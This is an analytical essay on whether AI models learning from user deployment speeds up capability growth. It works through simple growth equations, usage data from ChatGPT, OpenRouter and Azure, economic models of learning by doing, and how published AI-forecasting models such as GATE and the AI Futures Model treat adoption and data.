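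A faster schedule also doesn't show that lessons from users are arriving sooner. 新智元 attributes the acceleration to AI helping to build its successors, citing Anthropic's estimate that Claude could lead 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Faster improvement by other means makes the third premise harder to satisfy, because a lesson that takes six months to arrive is more likely to be about a weakness that developers have already fixed.

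For the most capable models, the longest delay may come after training, as in the months when only Anthropic's own staff could use Mythos. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls that in April the company called Mythos too dangerous to release because it could find and exploit security flaws. In June the public got Fable 5, a version that refuses security work, and three days later the US government placed it under export controls. OpenAI also held GPT-5.5 back from its API, the service through which other companies build products on its models, while it worked on safeguards. Faster training would not have given either company experience from customers any sooner, because those customers didn't yet have the model.

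## When the loop between adoption and capability speeds up

The data flywheel's fourth premise is that better models attract more use. This holds well in programming, where developers often switch to a better model soon after its release, and less well in much other work. But even where it holds, growth would accelerate only if a small gain in capability brought a very large amount of new work. Nobody has measured a response that strong. Potential new users also outnumber current users by only a few to one.

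### A minimal model

Let $D$ be the useful experience a model has learned from so far, and let $A$ be its capability. Suppose that capability grows as a power of experience, and that people bring the model more work as it improves:

$$A = D^{\gamma}, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = c\,A^{a}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ measures how much the model gains from experience. If we define capability as the inverse of the reducible error, $\gamma$ is the same number as the error exponent $\alpha$ in the law of diminishing returns. The exponent $a$ is the elasticity of use, so a model that is 1% more capable gets about $a$% more use. The constant $c$ sets the overall speed. Combining the two equations gives

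$$\frac{dD}{dt} = c\,D^{a\gamma}.$$

The outcome depends on the product $a\gamma$:

- Below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Capability eventually grows as $t^{\gamma/(1-a\gamma)}$.
- At exactly 1, experience and capability both grow exponentially.
- Above 1, growth is explosive. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, though some other limit would apply first.

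With $\gamma = 0.1$, growth would be explosive only if use responded to capability with an elasticity above 10. A model that was 10% better would need to attract about 2.6 times as much work, and one that was twice as good would need more than a thousand times as much. If $a = 2$, so that a model twice as good gets four times the work, capability grows only as about $t^{0.125}$, compared with $t^{0.1}$ if users didn't respond at all. The table gives results for other values.

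| $\gamma$ | Growth if use doesn't respond | Growth if $a = 1$ | Growth if $a = 2$ | Explosive if $a$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $t^{0.1}$ | $t^{0.11}$ | $t^{0.125}$ | 10 |
| 0.3 | $t^{0.3}$ | $t^{0.43}$ | $t^{0.75}$ | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | $t^{0.5}$ | $t$ | exponential | 2 |

Capability has no natural unit, so an elasticity of 10 depends on the scale we choose. Changing the scale changes both exponents but not their product. If we measure capability as $B = A^s$ instead, then $B = D^{s\gamma}$ and use is proportional to $B^{a/s}$, so the product is $s\gamma \times a/s = a\gamma$. This product is the percentage by which use rises when accumulated experience rises by 1%. Exponential growth requires use to double whenever accumulated experience doubles.

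Plotting use against accumulated use can easily give the wrong value for this number. If use grows exponentially for any reason, accumulated use eventually grows at the same rate, so the plot has a slope of 1 on logarithmic scales. A forecaster could conclude from that slope that the loop had reached the threshold, even if the developer had never trained on any sessions. A forecaster could get a better estimate by comparing a version of the model trained on use with one that wasn't, and measuring how much more work people brought to the first.

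A loop below the threshold can still matter. Suppose that better algorithms and more computation would by themselves raise capability at a steady rate $g$. If $a\gamma$ is below 1, the loop raises the long-run growth rate to

$$\frac{g}{1-a\gamma}.$$

With $a\gamma = 0.2$, progress is 25% faster, and with $a\gamma = 0.5$ it is twice as fast. In this case a fixed delay before lessons reach the model makes progress arrive later but doesn't lower its eventual rate.

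### Whether use follows capability, price or habit

The most detailed evidence comes from business customers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. They found that customers want better models. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to more capable models. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its traffic, and none had existed in February.

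Much of this movement is switching between models, though. Apart from xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, major releases caused no unusual jump in the total number of tokens. New versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mostly took work from older ones. A developer that wins work from a rival gains experience, but the industry as a whole gains none. New models also gain users fast and then level off within weeks, as Fradkin found in *Demand for LLMs* (2025).

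These comparisons cover the days around a release, so they would miss a company that took a year to reorganise a department around AI. The long-run value of $a$ could therefore be much higher than the short-run one. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusual in how readily they switch.

The response differs greatly by task. Demirer and colleagues scored models on a benchmark index and averaged the scores by what people used the models for. Programming averaged highest, at 0.51, and translation lowest, at 0.32, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Someone who is happy with a cheap model's translations has little reason to order more when a better model comes out, but a programmer whose agent keeps failing at a task may hand over far more work once it succeeds. So $a$ is probably large for a while after a model becomes good enough for some kind of work, then falls towards zero as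 people run out of that work. The loop could therefore speed up in one occupation after another even if it never speeds up overall.

Price also affects usage. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model, which kept quality nearly constant, and estimated a price elasticity of 1.11. At that elasticity, a host that cut its price by 10% would get about 12% more tokens. Total demand must respond less to price, because some of those tokens would come from other hosts and OpenRouter's software chooses hosts partly by price. Customers don't always buy the cheapest model. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average while costing six times as much as open ones.

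A developer can buy some experience by charging less. In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicts that AI companies will subsidise customers who let them train on their sessions, especially for difficult and economically important work. If that happens, the amount of experience a developer collects will depend partly on its budget, and inferring capability from use would produce misleading forecasts.

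Habit and distribution seem to matter more among consumers than among developers. OpenAI reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. On OpenRouter, where users can easily compare models, Anthropic, Google and xAI each led in usage for part of 2025. This makes ChatGPT's lead among consumers hard to explain by quality. Companies have habits too. On Azure, more than half used only one model in a given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work.

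### How many users are left

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and, according to OpenAI (2025), more than 800 million by October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026. The user base grew about eightfold in two years and then by about half the next year.

According to The Information, ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users in July 2026, seven months after OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion. CTV News reported that OpenAI had faced more competition. Its models improved a great deal over this period, so better models don't guarantee a developer more users when its competitors' models are improving too.

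The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet (ITU, 2026). That is 76% of the world's population and 5.25 times OpenAI's user count. If all of them used the model and each provided as much experience as an existing user does, experience would accumulate 5.25 times as fast. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the model would eventually be only about 18% more capable than if the user base had stayed the same ($5.25^{0.1} \approx 1.18$).

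A ceiling also changes the shape of the curve. Once experience arrives at a constant maximum rate, $D$ grows in proportion to time and capability grows as $t^{\gamma}$, even if $a\gamma$ was above 1 beforehand. Explosive growth that depended on signing up new people would end when there were no more people to sign up.

Later growth therefore has to come from longer and harder work for each user, and from agents that work without supervision. Usage of this kind is already growing much faster than the number of users. OpenAI's API handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025. Coconote's transcript of the keynote by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives about 300 million for 2023, while Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, recorded 200 million. So API traffic grew 20- to 30-fold while ChatGPT's users grew eightfold. By the time ChatGPT had 900 million users, the API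 was handling more than 15 billion tokens a minute, two and a half times the October rate.

API traffic comes from other companies' products, so dividing it by the number of ChatGPT users wouldn't give the work done per person. But the same trend appears at Cursor, where Jackson and colleagues wrote of 10- to 100-fold increases in the volume of text their models process. Agent use also still has plenty of room to grow. According to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), just over 35 million people a week use OpenAI's agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, which is about 3% of the company's users.

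Tokens are a poor measure of experience, however. An agent might produce a million tokens on a job and get a single judgment from its user. If agents use ten times as many tokens to do the same number of jobs, the developer pays ten times as much for the same number of judgments. Failed tests and error messages can provide more evidence during a job, which is one reason to expect the loop to run faster in programming than in work where only a person can tell whether the result is good.

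### Learning by doing and the data economy

Economists have studied loops like this one for decades. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, cited the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by nearly 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. Arrow attributed the improvement to experience. In a factory with a fixed workforce, output rises in proportion to productivity, so $a = 1$ and the loop depends on $\gamma$ alone.

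Groth's *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing* (2015) collects estimates of this exponent. In shipyards during the Second World War, each doubling of the number of Liberty ships built cut the labour needed per ship by 12% to 24%, which implies a $\gamma$ of about 0.17 to 0.35. Data on aircraft frames suggest about a third. With an exponent of a third, productivity in a yard with a constant workforce would grow roughly as the square root of time. Groth considers anything much above two thirds implausible for a whole economy, even after allowing for companies learning from one another. With an exponent below 1, learning supports steady growth only if the workforce keeps growing, which for AI corresponds to a steadily growing amount of use.

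Pooled learning has an advantage over learning in a shipyard, because a lesson that one copy of the model learns can reach all the others in the next update. But if copying only multiplies the experience available at each moment, it raises $c$ and leaves $a\gamma$ unchanged. The model would improve sooner but still follow the same kind of curve.

A power law at least lets capability rise forever. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, argue that the returns to data are bounded. In their model, companies produce data as a by-product of doing business and use it to predict the best way to make their product. In the simplest version, expected quality is

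$$\bar{A} - \sigma_u^2 - \frac{1}{\Omega},$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the quality a company would achieve with perfect foresight, $\sigma_u^2$ is the loss from events nobody could predict, and $\Omega$ is the precision of its forecasts, which rises with data. However much data it collects, quality never exceeds $\bar{A} - \sigma_u^2$.

Suppose that limit is 10. When $\Omega = 0.2$, quality is 5, and 1% more precision raises it by 1%. When $\Omega = 1$, quality is 9, and 1% more precision raises it by only 0.11%. By $\Omega = 10$, the gain is 0.01%. The loop's $\gamma$ therefore starts high and shrinks towards zero. A company with little data can grow faster and faster for a time, because better products bring more sales and more data, but its growth then slows and stops. Data also loses value in this model as conditions change.

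The bound is convincing for jobs such as predicting demand, where a forecast can't be better than perfect, but less so for writing software or doing research, where nobody knows what the best possible work would look like. Farboodi and Veldkamp themselves make an exception for research. If data helps a company discover better technology, and each discovery builds on earlier ones, growth can continue without limit. They add that this requires believing that information from ordinary transactions can lead to such discoveries. For AI, the equivalent would be usage data that helped developers find better training methods, rather than data that only corrected a model's mistakes.

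### When agents pay for more agents

The strongest case for explosive growth adds investment to the loop. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which work generates data, the data trains AI models, and the AI models take over more of the work. Unlike the data in the earlier model, this data never loses its value, and companies can copy the AI models trained on it. If the stock of machines is fixed, automation may start fast but eventually slows, and the share of tasks that people do shrinks only as a power of time. If companies can use their output to build more machines, growth becomes explosive, even when each additional piece of data is worth much less than the last.

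A simplified version shows why. Let $K$ be the number of machines, and suppose they do work at a rate $AK$. Each unit of work produces a unit of experience and pays for $s$ new machines:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = AK, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = sAK$$

Machines then accumulate in proportion to experience, so that eventually $K \approx sD$. Since $A = D^{\gamma}$, experience grows as

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \approx s\,D^{1+\gamma}.$$

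The exponent is above 1 for any positive $\gamma$, so even very slow learning leads to an explosion. A limit on the number of human users doesn't prevent this, because the machines supply the additional work.

It could still take a long time. If $\gamma = 0.1$ and accumulated experience is now growing fast enough to double in a year, the equation's solution reaches infinity after about 14 years, and capability takes about seven years to double. Most of the early growth comes from building machines, which would make output grow exponentially even if the machines learned nothing.

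The result also depends on assumptions that today's AI industry may not meet. Customers have to keep paying for the extra work, chip factories and power stations have to expand with demand, and models have to keep learning from the work when no person is checking it. If data ages, or if the returns to it are bounded as in the data-economy model, $\gamma$ falls over time and explosive growth may never happen. A forecaster who expects use to drive explosive growth therefore has to defend a forecast of investment in computing as well as a claim about how much models learn from their work.

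## What published forecasting models assume about adoption and data

Three of the most detailed models of AI progress are Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), Epoch AI's GATE (2025) and the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model (2025). None has a separate term for data gained from deployment. In the first two, adoption matters because it brings in money for chips and research. In the third, it is mainly evidence of how capable AI has become. A forecaster who believes in the data flywheel would have to add a term for it, and whether that term sped up or slowed down the forecast would depend on whether experience from deployment replaces research or has to accompany it.

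### The equations the models share

All three models track effective compute $E$, which is training computation $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, $A$:

$$E = A \times C$$

Research makes the algorithms more efficient. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a common form of the relationship:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

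Here $K$ is the computing power available for experiments, $L$ is research labour, and $F$ combines the two into research effort. The constant $\theta$ sets the scale, $\phi$ determines whether further improvements get easier or harder to find, and $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. As AI takes over research tasks, $L$ grows, which makes $A$ grow faster and leads to better AI.

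These equations have no term for users, but $A$ may include some of what developers learn from them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats better filtering of training data as a software innovation, because it lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* likewise counts improvements in data quality as algorithmic progress. If a developer used Cursor's logs to make a better model with the same training budget, a forecaster would record the gain as a better algorithm. So the models can include learning from use, but they assume it proceeds at the same pace as research, however many users there are.

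### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson divided the world's cognitive work into tasks and asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do them all. Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. That increase would take almost six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. Davidson thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold a year and could be as fast as a hundredfold, because AI would do more of the research and investors would spend more as AI became more valuable.

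Davidson counts AI as "readily" able to do 20% of tasks once companies could easily use it for them, even if none do, so the measure doesn't depend on adoption. He expected the step from 20% to 100% to take about three years, but expected companies to need about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in over 95%. These guesses are consistent only if AI can learn to do most jobs before it has done them. If the last tasks required experience from real workplaces, capability couldn't be about seven years ahead of deployment.

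Davidson also considered that a company might keep its best systems in-house and use them to build better ones. In the model, the company then loses some revenue but no training data. Davidson does discuss data when considering which tasks are easy to automate, since AI does better where it has many human demonstrations to learn from. That affects the size of the gap between 20% and 100%, but not how using AI might help close it.

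With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted that AI would become able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040. Computing power and algorithms, both already inputs to the model, then improved faster than expected. The AI Futures Project reports that updating only these inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### GATE: adoption as a source of money

GATE places the same kind of calculation inside a model of the world economy. Its loop has four steps.

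1. Society invests part of its output in chips and in research on hardware and software.
2. The investment increases the supply of effective compute, and some of it goes into training.
3. Better-trained AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks.
4. Automation raises output, which leaves more to invest.

For software, the second step works through spending on research, $I_S$:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta_S\,A^{-\phi_S}\,I_S^{\lambda_S}$$

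A positive $\phi_S$ means that each further improvement costs more than the last. In the third step, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

$$f(E) = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10}E - \log_{10}E_{\text{full}} + \Delta}{\Delta}$$

$E_{\text{full}}$ is the effective compute needed to automate everything, $f_0$ is the share already automated, and $\Delta$ is the number of factors of ten in effective compute over which automation happens. The formula applies only within that range, and $E$ includes an allowance for extra compute at inference. If $\Delta$ is 4 and 10% of tasks are already automated, a model with a hundredth of the effective compute needed for full automation can do 55% of them.

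In the fourth step, output $Y$ depends on the combined work of people and AI, $M$, on physical capital $K_p$ and on resources in fixed supply, $R$:

$$Y = Z\,M^{1-\alpha-\mu}\,K_p^{\alpha}\,R^{\mu}$$

$Z$ is the general level of technology, which stays constant, and $\alpha$ and $\mu$ set how much capital and fixed resources matter. Consumption and all investment together can't exceed $Y$. In GATE, using AI improves it only through this budget. If a government banned every commercial use of AI but paid for the same chips and research that customers would have funded, AI capabilities would improve at the same rate.

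Serving users even slows training in the short run, because both draw on one supply of effective compute:

$$E_{\text{training}} + E_{\text{serving}} \le E_{\text{total}}$$

In GATE, a chip used to answer customers' questions can't also train the next model, so it contributes only the money it earns. If models learned from deployment, the same chip would also produce experience for them to learn from, and GATE would understate the value of serving users.

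In GATE, a single planner who wants to maximise people's long-run consumption puts AI to work wherever the benefits exceed the costs. The model leaves out brand loyalty and slow-moving companies. With its median settings, GATE predicts full automation of cognitive work in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI cautions that such results follow from the chosen assumptions and aren't its own forecasts.

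*GATE* deliberately leaves out data. It acknowledges that developers can update a model after deployment, but keeps training and use separate because training is a one-off cost and each use costs extra. Its limitations section warns that leaving out data could make the predicted dates too early, especially for work that needs physical experiments, and proposes adding data as an input that complements computing power. The concern is mainly that data will run short, and *GATE* doesn't discuss the possibility that a growing number of users would supply more of it.

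### The AI Futures Model: data in step with algorithms

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, models AI research in more detail and the rest of the economy in less detail. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make the company's human researchers obsolete. To get from the first to the second, AI has to acquire what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. After the second milestone, the model covers how AI systems improve themselves.

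The December 2025 version estimated how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One extrapolates coding uplift $u$, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies:

$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

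Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift $u_0$ of 2, a doubling time $d$ of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With these values, the uplift's excess over 1 has to grow 19-fold, which takes about 21 months and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The other new method brings in adoption by extrapolating revenue. A simple version from December 2025 started with about $20 billion in annual revenue at the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The method treats revenue as evidence of capability but doesn't model any effect it has on capability. If a company doubled its revenue through better marketing, the extrapolation would bring the forecast forward even though the company's models hadn't improved. If models learn from deployment, the new customers would also help improve them, but the forecaster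 would need a separate equation to estimate by how much.

Since the August update, the model also simulates the training run that has to take place before a software improvement reaches the leading AI, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff. This delay resembles the cycle time in the data flywheel, but it applies to researchers' ideas rather than usage data.

Eli Lifland wrote in December 2025 that the model implicitly treats "any data progress" as proportional to algorithmic progress. This seems reasonable for training environments and synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce faster with better tools. It is much harder to defend for data from customers. If AI made research ten times faster, the assumption would imply that lessons from customers also arrived ten times faster, even if the number of customers and the time they took to judge the work stayed the same.

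The size of the error depends on how much customers' data contributes to progress. Suppose that a third of software progress comes from this data and the rest from algorithms, and that the two contributions add up. If algorithms then improve ten times as fast while developers keep learning from the data at the same rate, software progress becomes seven times as fast ($\tfrac{2}{3}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{3}$), instead of ten. If better algorithms were useless without new lessons from the data, software progress might hardly speed up at all.

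### Two views of data in December 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model but disagreed about how to correct for what it left out. Lifland moved a median date from late 2030 to mid 2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data bottlenecks. The year and a half added to the median therefore shouldn't all be attributed to data. Lifland didn't say how much of the change was due to data, guessing only that modelling it would lengthen timelines "a bit", mainly where developers couldn't rely on synthetic data.

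Kokotajlo thought it plausible that current AI was poor at continual learning and sample efficiency, and that progress on both might have covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But Kokotajlo doubted that AI needed human-level ability in either to speed up AI research dramatically. Learning from all deployed agents might make up for needing more data than a person does, and large stores of files, regular weight updates and quickly built training environments might make up for the lack of continual learning.

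The fleet argument is that if an AI needs a thousand times as many examples as a person to learn a skill, a thousand copies doing the same work can collect them in the time one person would take. The argument works well for common tasks with quick, reliable results, such as fixing a program until its tests pass. It is weaker when the copies keep meeting the same situations, and it fails when only a few of them ever do the task.

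The fleet could also consist of agents working on the AI company's own research. Kokotajlo was discussing the automation of that research, so the argument could be right even if the company with the most users has no advantage.

### The November 2026 update

Both of those forecasts are now out of date. On November 10, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

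Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and internal results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

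*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this ruled out many of the fastest-growing simulations. Simpler extrapolations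 gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, using trends such as research taste, the uplift that staff report and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. These trends all come from inside AI research and don't measure what models learn from customers.

METR's estimate is consistent with such learning but isn't evidence of it. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for a factor of 1.7, everything else accounts for a factor of about 1.18. User data could be part of that remainder, or part of AI's share, for instance if Claude now turns customers' sessions into training tasks that engineers used to build by hand. If user data had been adding to progress at a steady rate since 2024, it would have raised the old and new pace equally and wouldn't show up as acceleration.

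The possibility matters for what people infer from the doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both better algorithms and training compute. If algorithms used to supply half of it and compute growth hasn't changed, they now have to improve three times as fast to double the total, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Research needs both labour ($L$) and computing power for experiments ($K$). If the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to $\sqrt{KL}$, speeding up research two to three times with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on a factor of about ten.

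Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12, which fits Cotra's estimate well. But in this calculation, all gains come from either training compute or research. If experience from use supplied some of the gain, a smaller speed-up in research would explain the same doubling, and a forecaster who extrapolated from a factor of ten would start too high.

### Adding experience as a substitute

The simplest way to add learning from deployment is to let it do part of the work of better algorithms. If $D$ is the experience a model has learned from, effective compute becomes

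$$E = A \times C \times D^{\kappa}.$$

The exponent $\kappa$ measures how far experience can replace research or computing power. If $\kappa = 1$, doubling the stock of experience has the same effect as doubling the training computation. Nobody has measured $\kappa$ for a general-purpose model. The forecaster has to take any gains from usage data out of $A$, or the forecast will count them twice.

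Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and research and computing power together raise effective compute tenfold a year, so the milestone is three years away. If experience also doubles every year and $\kappa = 1$, the milestone arrives in 2.3 years ($3 \div 1.3$, since doubling adds 0.3 orders of magnitude a year). With $\kappa = 0.3$, it arrives only about three months early.

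Learning from deployment brings the date of the milestone forward but hardly changes the speed of takeoff. Suppose that, after the milestone, AI raises effective compute ten times as fast, and that takeoff requires a further 100,000-fold increase. Without experience from use, takeoff lasts six months. With it, and with $\kappa = 1$, takeoff lasts 5.8 months, because experience from use accumulates at the same rate as before while research is much faster. The exception is an explosive loop, in which experience speeds up along with research.

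### Adding experience as a requirement

The other possibility is that experience and research need each other, as *GATE* proposes for data and computing power. In the strictest version, whichever is scarcer sets the limit:

$$E = \min\!\left(A\,C,\; b\,D^{\kappa}\right)$$

The constant $b$ converts experience into the same units as effective compute. In a milder version, plentiful research could partly make up for scarce experience:

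$$E = \left[w\,(A\,C)^{\rho} + (1-w)\,(b\,D^{\kappa})^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho < 0$$

The weight $w$ sets the importance of research. The more negative $\rho$ is, the closer the formula comes to the strict version. GATE uses the same kind of formula to combine the economy's tasks, so the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest.

The table applies the strict version to the earlier example. It assumes that reaching the milestone requires 16 times today's stock of experience and that takeoff requires eight times that amount.

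| Role of experience from use | Time to the milestone | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 6 months |
| Substitute ($\kappa = 1$), doubling every year | 2.3 years | 5.8 months |
| Required, doubling every year | 4 years | 3 years |
| Required, doubling every 8 months | 3 years | 20 months |
| Required, doubling every 3 months | 3 years | 6 months |

A requirement for experience from deployment can delay the milestone, but it has more effect on takeoff, when research speeds up and the supply of experience may not. If experience doubles every eight months, a forecaster who ignored deployment would get the date of the milestone right but expect takeoff to be more than three times as fast as it turned out to be. If experience doubles every three months, the requirement makes no difference. If it grows by 50% a year, roughly the latest growth rate of ChatGPT's user base, a 16-fold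 increase would take almost seven years, although agents' work is growing much faster than the number of users.

METR's findings are evidence against the idea that a need for experience from use is already slowing progress at Anthropic. Its team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where developers least need customers to tell them whether the work is good. Based on this evidence, a forecaster could accept that a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist in 2027 and still expect a longer wait for AI that outperforms experts in every other field. The November forecast of a 35% to 65% chance of such AI before 2028 would therefore change more than the other November forecasts if experience from use turned out to be necessary.

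## Whether rapid AI progress needs experience from the wider economy

AI research can probably speed up a great deal without data from the rest of the economy, but AI will need such data to master other occupations. Gathering it could take months or many years, depending on how much future learning methods need. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects it to take years because he thinks AI has to work throughout the economy before it can outperform people in most fields. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects months, because AI could first improve itself inside a data centre and become a very efficient learner.

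### The case that deployment has to come first

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagined copies of one model doing different jobs and pooling what they learned, so that the model was in effect learning every job in the world. Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thought it might quickly turn a model that could learn on the job into a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, even without further improvements to its algorithms.

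Patel claimed that wide deployment could be enough. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the bolder claim that it is necessary. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in isolation to get better at benchmarks without getting better at the work they represent. His argument has four premises.

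1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need for practice.
3. More efficient learning can't make up for data that doesn't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply the missing data.

If all four hold, the data has to come from using AI for real work. It also has to be collected in sequence, because each attempt must finish before the next can build on it.

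Reed cites the uneven performance of today's models as evidence that they need to practise. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if reinforcement learning generalised well, AI companies would have shown it by now. This is reasonable evidence about current methods, but it can't rule out a better method.

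Reed distinguishes between text about a task and a record of someone doing it. Code is a programmer's work itself, whereas a politician's biography leaves out most of the steps that won the election. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to code well would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks AI companies face a similar lack of data for most other tasks. But Reed doesn't distinguish data that nobody has from data that exists outside AI companies. An insurer's files, for example, may record thousands of claims, with the handlers' notes and the eventual payments. A more efficient learner could learn a lot from those files if it had access to them.

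Reed argues that simulations won't help, for two reasons. The first is that AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether their models were improving at work they had never observed. Even in coding, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench benchmark. The second reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that whether a product is good depends on what millions of people choose, and nobody has that information until they choose.

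The limit Hayek described also applies to human experts. An entrepreneur can't know in advance what customers will buy, so an AI could match or beat entrepreneurs by learning from the market faster than they do. It would still need access to the market, but perhaps not years of deployment beforehand.

Reed credits the AI policy researcher Herbie Bradley with a further argument, that jobs change as AI takes over parts of them. Suppose a model learns from last year's records how to handle insurance claims. Once it handles the routine ones, customers and fraudsters may change how they file claims, and the people left in the department do different work. The developer would have to keep collecting data after deployment, however good the original data was.

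### The case for starting inside a data centre

Davidson's September 2026 essay for Forethought starts by separating three kinds of data shortage:

- **Quantity:** the developer needs more examples of a kind it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles.
- **Quality:** the developer has examples of a skill but needs better ones, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard mathematics problems.
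- **Coverage:** the developer has no examples of a skill, such as operating the machines in a factory.

Reed's argument is mostly about coverage. Davidson agrees that coverage will be a problem but expects its effects to differ across the three phases of the forecast.

| Phase | Data shortages | Likely effect, according to Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling until AI matches humans at AI research | Quantity and quality already limit pretraining; coverage may be poor for skills such as research judgment | Possibly a significant delay |
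| Software intelligence explosion | Coverage of newly invented techniques; quality beyond human level | A slowdown, but probably not more than a doubling of its length |
| Learning other occupations | Coverage of most jobs | AI learns most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion |

Davidson isn't worried about the quantity of data during the intelligence explosion, because software progress means getting the same capability from less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

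The possible delay in the first phase is a larger concession than the essay's title suggests. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to build training data for most parts of AI research, one at a time. Reed goes further in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (Transformer, July 2026), saying that missing data will slow the automation of research itself. His examples include research taste, running enormous computing clusters and making chips. Chipmaking is a poor example because a software intelligence explosion doesn't need new chips. Research taste is a better one, but an AI company can collect data on it from its own staff.

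### Two costs that Davidson accepts

Davidson expects AI to still be worse than human researchers at learning when the intelligence explosion starts. The explosion starts when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. AI would reach that point through speed, numbers and knowledge, despite needing far more data than a person to learn something new.

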